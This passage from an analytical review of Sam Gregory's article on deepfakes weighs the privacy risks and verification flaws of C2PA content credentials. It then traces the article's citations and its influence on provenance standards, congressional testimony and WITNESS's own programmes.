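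Metadata stripping may be part of the reason. As long as most genuine footage reaches viewers without credentials, a police spokesman gains little by pointing out that a video lacks them. The pressure on bystanders would grow if phones signed footage by default and platforms stopped removing the manifests. C2PA's supporters want both changes, so the technology's success would properly test Gregory's prediction.

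How audiences would react is uncertain. Ivens and Gregory relied on a 2017 Dartmouth study of warnings about false news. Tags on false headlines made people believe them less, as intended, but a general warning also lowered belief in true headlines. In a 2020 post, Gregory extended this "spillover effect" to provenance, suggesting that marks on some footage would cast suspicion on the rest. The inference is plausible but loose, because the study tested warnings, while a credential is meant to reassure. A closer test would show people the bystander's unsigned clip, either alone or among signed ones, and compare how many believed it. In his 2024 thesis, Gregory was still calling for research on how audiences receive authenticity claims.

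### Surveillance and unreliable proof

WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* returns to the danger of exposure. It names journalists, human rights defenders and documentary filmmakers as the people most at risk, in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*. Credentials can link a person to a particular video with cryptographic precision, and over time the links add up to a profile. Even a bystander who signs under a pseudonym could be at risk, since being identified in one clip might reveal that they signed all the others with the same signature. People who check a video may leave a trace too. WITNESS built the report around scenarios of what an adversary could do, which is a sensible way to look for dangers before they occur but cannot show how often people have been harmed.

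The proof may also be unsound. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed the specifications and tested products that use them. They found that an attacker can replace the trusted timestamp on a file without detection. They also changed the GPS location in a photo from a Pixel 10 Pro, and a conforming checker displayed the false location without a warning. Separately, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one conforming tool still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid.

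This weakness comes partly from an attempt to protect privacy. To learn whether a certificate has been revoked, a viewer's software normally asks the authority about that certificate, which can reveal to the authority whose work the viewer is looking at. C2PA therefore made the check optional. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that software could instead download a list of all revoked certificates, which would reveal much less, but C2PA forbids such lists. If they are right, the standard weakened security and still protected privacy less than it could have.

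A C2PA drafter told the World Privacy Forum that most earlier demonstrations of forged credentials exposed faulty products, perhaps built on old versions, rather than flaws in the specifications. That defence is weak here, because this study found faults in versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specifications themselves. The conformance programme also gives little reassurance, since it relies largely on companies' reports on their own products and nobody inspects the code. Version 2.3 and the Pixel incorporate some of the researchers' suggestions, so at least some of the problems can be fixed.

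The most worrying finding for witnesses may be that credentials expire. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed it a year later, although the file had not changed. Police violence cases can take more than a year to reach court, so a defence lawyer could run a bystander's clip through an official checker and get a failure even if the bystander had done everything right. Gregory warned about people demanding proof that witnesses cannot safely give, and these results suggest that the proof people demand may also expire.

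### Laws on provenance and labelling

So far, legal pressure falls mainly on AI companies. The transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act, which came into force at the beginning of August 2026, cover disclosing AI and marking what it produces, but do not require anyone to sign a genuine video. Marks & Clerk, a law firm that helps companies comply, writes in *When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights* that people had assumed such rules were inherently good until WITNESS's report raised the risks. Credentials are now spreading through cameras, phones and platforms as well as AI tools, so a system that many people justify as a way to label AI can also record who filmed a real event.

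The European rules are still some distance from the co-option that Gregory feared, in which a "fake news" law would make it illegal to post the bystander's clip without a signature. C2PA's harms assessment lists such a law as a potential abuse. Some governments issue digital certificates to all their citizens, and C2PA describes how one of them could require journalists to sign their footage with these, under their own names.

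## How the article has been cited and used

The article had only 12 citations by early 2024, according to an appendix to Gregory's thesis dated March of that year. Two of his other journal articles had many more. "Ubiquitous witnesses" (2015), about live-streaming and video filmed as evidence, had 65, and "Cameras everywhere revisited" (2019), a review of how technology helps and hinders human rights work, had 32.

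| Work | Year | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| "Ubiquitous witnesses" | 2015 | 65 |
| "Kony 2012 Through a Prism of Video Advocacy Practices and Trends" | 2012 | 53 |
| "Cameras everywhere revisited" | 2019 | 32 |
| "Human Rights Made Visible" | 2012 | 22 |
| "The Participatory Panopticon and Human Rights" | 2012 | 16 |
| The article on deepfakes in *Journalism* | 2021 | 12 |
| White paper of the Content Authenticity Initiative (contributing author) | 2020 | 9 |
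| *Mal-uses of AI-generated Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* | 2018 | 3 |

Gregory does not say which index these figures come from. One entry in the appendix links to Google Scholar, which may be the source of all of them.

The article was also much newer than most of the others. It had received roughly four to six citations a year, compared with seven or eight for "Ubiquitous witnesses" and about seven for "Cameras everywhere revisited". New articles tend to be cited slowly at first, so even these rates may exaggerate the difference. The count is almost three years old and predates the video generators of 2025, so the total is probably much higher now.

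Citations are a poor guide to influence outside universities, though. Gregory credits two works with changing industry standards, the 2018 report and *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*, but the report had three citations and the appendix has no entry for *Ticks*.

### What citing works take from the article

The MediaCommons essay on deepfake claims cites the article in connection with harm outside rich countries and raises the same concern about access to detection. The essay's point about mistaken claims by people without power complicates Gregory's argument but does not dispute it.

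WITNESS, Gregory's own organisation, has also cited the article on the risks of provenance systems. In a June 2025 paper that he co-wrote, WITNESS groups it with the 2018 and 2019 reports as research showing that provenance tools must protect privacy. Because WITNESS is citing its own research, this isn't evidence that anyone else has adopted the argument.

Two other papers list the article among their references, but the lists don't show why they cite it. A 2023 *Digital Journalism* paper about fact-checkers lists it alongside an earlier piece on detection that Gregory wrote with Eric French. A paper completed after November 2022 lists it with "Cameras everywhere revisited" and a study of digital witnessing in war zones. That combination may reflect an interest in Gregory's ideas about witnessing, but most of the paper's other references are about law, detection and the uses of deepfakes,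 so the citation could easily be a passing mention.

Writers who use the concept of distant witnessing can cite an older source, Gregory's "Ubiquitous witnesses". Scholars had long written about people who watch disasters or terrorism from afar, and in that work Gregory applied the term to activists who act on what they see by joining a live stream, remixing footage or analysing it for evidence. He names two authors who took up such ideas, Martini in 2018 and Richardson in 2020. Both published before the Journalism article appeared, so the credit belongs to his earlier work.

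Some of Gregory's influence on deepfake research also comes from his other work. Jacobsen (2024), in *Deepfakes and the promise of algorithmic detectability*, complains that few scholars have looked critically at the politics of detection. He cites one notable exception, a 2021 Tech Policy Press piece by Gregory and several co-authors about who should have access to detection tools.

Jacobsen's main example is a detection contest that Meta organised in 2019, with WITNESS on the committee that oversaw it. More than 2,000 participants trained models on about 115,000 deepfake videos. The winning model had an average precision of 82.56% on the public data but only 65.18% on videos the organisers held back. Jacobsen argues that better models would not solve the problem, because sorting everything into real or fake leaves no room for parody and satire. Gregory has a similar worry about satire and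 remix, but Jacobsen does not cite his article on this point. He does cite a WITNESS report on deepfake satire by Henry Ajder and Joshua Glick. Gregory and Jacobsen may have reached the same conclusion separately.

### Influence on technical standards

Gregory's work has had more visible effects on industry standards than on scholarship, but much of that influence predates the article. The main account of this influence is Gregory's own, written for his doctorate by published work. Candidates for that degree have to show that their publications matter, so he had a strong incentive to present the evidence as favorably as he could.

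The Content Authenticity Initiative, led by Adobe, Twitter and the New York Times, published its white paper in August 2020. WITNESS co-wrote the paper and sat on the working group with Microsoft, Truepic, the BBC and others. Gregory writes that WITNESS had shared its report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* with senior people at Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, and that the initiative's launch conference included a presentation of the report's findings.

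He then matches the report's concerns to principles in the white paper. The principles cover privacy, global use and cost, and one calls for a review of how people might abuse the system, including threats to human rights. The white paper also treats human rights activists as one of three main groups whose workflows the system must support.

The two documents do match, but Gregory helped to write both. The match shows that he could get human rights concerns into a text written largely by technology and media companies, which is a significant achievement. We can't tell from it how much those companies would have done without him.

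WITNESS joined C2PA when it formed in 2021 and helped to draft its guiding principles. WITNESS says this was useful because, when someone proposed a feature that threatened privacy, its staff could point to a principle that members had already accepted instead of arguing from scratch that privacy mattered. WITNESS also pushed for the taskforce on threats and harms. The taskforce's assessment now lists 38 possible harms, and WITNESS held consultations for the assessment in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok.

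Gregory credits *Ticks* with shaping C2PA's approach and says the later harms analysis "further consolidated the validity" of the findings in *Ticks*. The consultations for that analysis included people who were not part of the original interviews, but WITNESS led both projects, so the confirmation is weaker than if a separate team had done the analysis.

WITNESS counts the article among the research that informed its role in C2PA. The article appeared online in the same year that C2PA formed, so the early principles probably owe more to the two reports and the regional workshops. The article may have had more effect on later versions of the harms assessment, which WITNESS treats as a continuing process.

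Even a small influence on C2PA could matter, because its specifications are feeding into JPEG Trust, a framework for trust in images, and into a planned international standard, ISO 22144. But in 2025 WITNESS still thought it too early to tell whether companies would put addressing the harms it had identified ahead of their commercial interests. It also doubted that other groups could easily repeat its experience, because it had got involved before the rules were fixed and had specialist staff and some money. Older standards bodies are often slower to change and less open to newcomers.

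### Editorials, hearings and WITNESS's own plans

Gregory credits the 2018 report and the article together with influencing public debate, and says that this research informed a Washington Post editorial and several testimonies to Congress. The editorial was published in 2019, and Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, gave one of the testimonies to the House Intelligence Committee in June of that year. The published article could not have informed either, because it came out two years later, but the 2018 report and the consultations then under way could have.

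Gregory gave two of the later testimonies himself, to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023 and a House subcommittee that November. At a hearing he could present his findings directly to legislators, which may matter more than a footnote in a committee report. The invitations show that Congress wanted to hear from Gregory, but they are weak evidence that the article itself changed anyone's mind.

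*Ticks* has a separate list of credits, including a 2022 Federal Trade Commission report to Congress and inquiries in the UK House of Lords. For press coverage, Gregory links to a Google News search for his own name with "deepfakes" or "AI". This search can find stories that quote him, but it cannot separate the article's effect from that of his interviews, reports and campaigning.

The article's clearest practical use may be inside WITNESS, which had more than 50 staff in twelve countries when Gregory wrote his thesis. He describes the article in it as a continuing roadmap for dealing with both deepfakes and the harm that solutions could cause. The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force of 2023 fits that roadmap. It also meets a request for usable detection tools that workshop participants made in 2019, so the article may have documented an existing need more than it led to the Force.

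### *Fortify the Truth*

Gregory wrote the article before tools that turn a typed description into a convincing image or video became widely available. He addressed their spread in "Fortify the Truth", which the *Journal of Human Rights Practice* published ahead of print in 2023. He presents it as a first publication in a new line of research on how to keep human rights documentation credible as synthetic media becomes more versatile and easier to make.

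Like the article, the new line of research addresses who gets to define the threat. Gregory thinks generative AI worsens problems he had already described in 2018 and in the article, especially the exclusion of much of the world from decisions about which harms matter. Work on detection and provenance therefore still has to start from global priorities. People also need access to detection tools and, as the Myanmar video shows, the skill to use them.

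The issue is more urgent now because a human rights group has to plan for convincing fakes as an ordinary possibility. WITNESS carried the theme into its regional work and used the phrase "fortifying the truth" for consultations in 2024.

Gregory also wants to develop the article's discussion of satire and remix. He takes one idea from Graham Meikle, a media scholar and one of his thesis supervisors, who argues that deepfakes are inherently remixes because the software learns from existing material. If Meikle is right, a platform cannot treat remix as a small exception to its rules on deepfakes and would have to judge what each video is for.

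### Limits that Gregory acknowledges

Gregory is fairly direct about the weaknesses of his research, including the article's limited use of science and technology studies, a field that examines how technologies and societies shape each other. He thinks this field could strengthen the theory behind his work on infrastructure and help him turn findings into policy. It might also supply earlier cases where an optional technical standard became a condition of being believed or served. Such cases would be the most useful addition to his argument about the ratchet effect, which otherwise relies heavily on prediction.

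He also writes as a practitioner and sometimes runs the projects he studies. He calls this a position of "privileged proximity and access". It let him learn from activists whom a university researcher might have struggled to reach, but it also meant that his research questions often grew out of WITNESS's programmes. Some journals asked him for reflections on his professional work, and he often responded with essays. He adds that he comes from the Global North, while much of his research concerns people who do not.

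He is most critical of his early methods. He says the first publications in the thesis, above all "The Participatory Panopticon" (2012), should have explained more clearly how he reached his conclusions. He had often used speculation and provocation, which attracted attention but made his method harder to see. He now wants to use more rigorous methods for thinking about the future.

Gregory also thinks his early work paid too little attention to how people from around the world were left out of platforms' decisions. He thinks this improved from the 2018 project onward, a period that includes the article. In later research he wants to go further with the University of Washington's Diverse Voices method, which consults under-represented groups about technology policy, and with design justice, which gives people affected by a technology a larger part in designing it. Either could give workshop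 participants more say over the questions.
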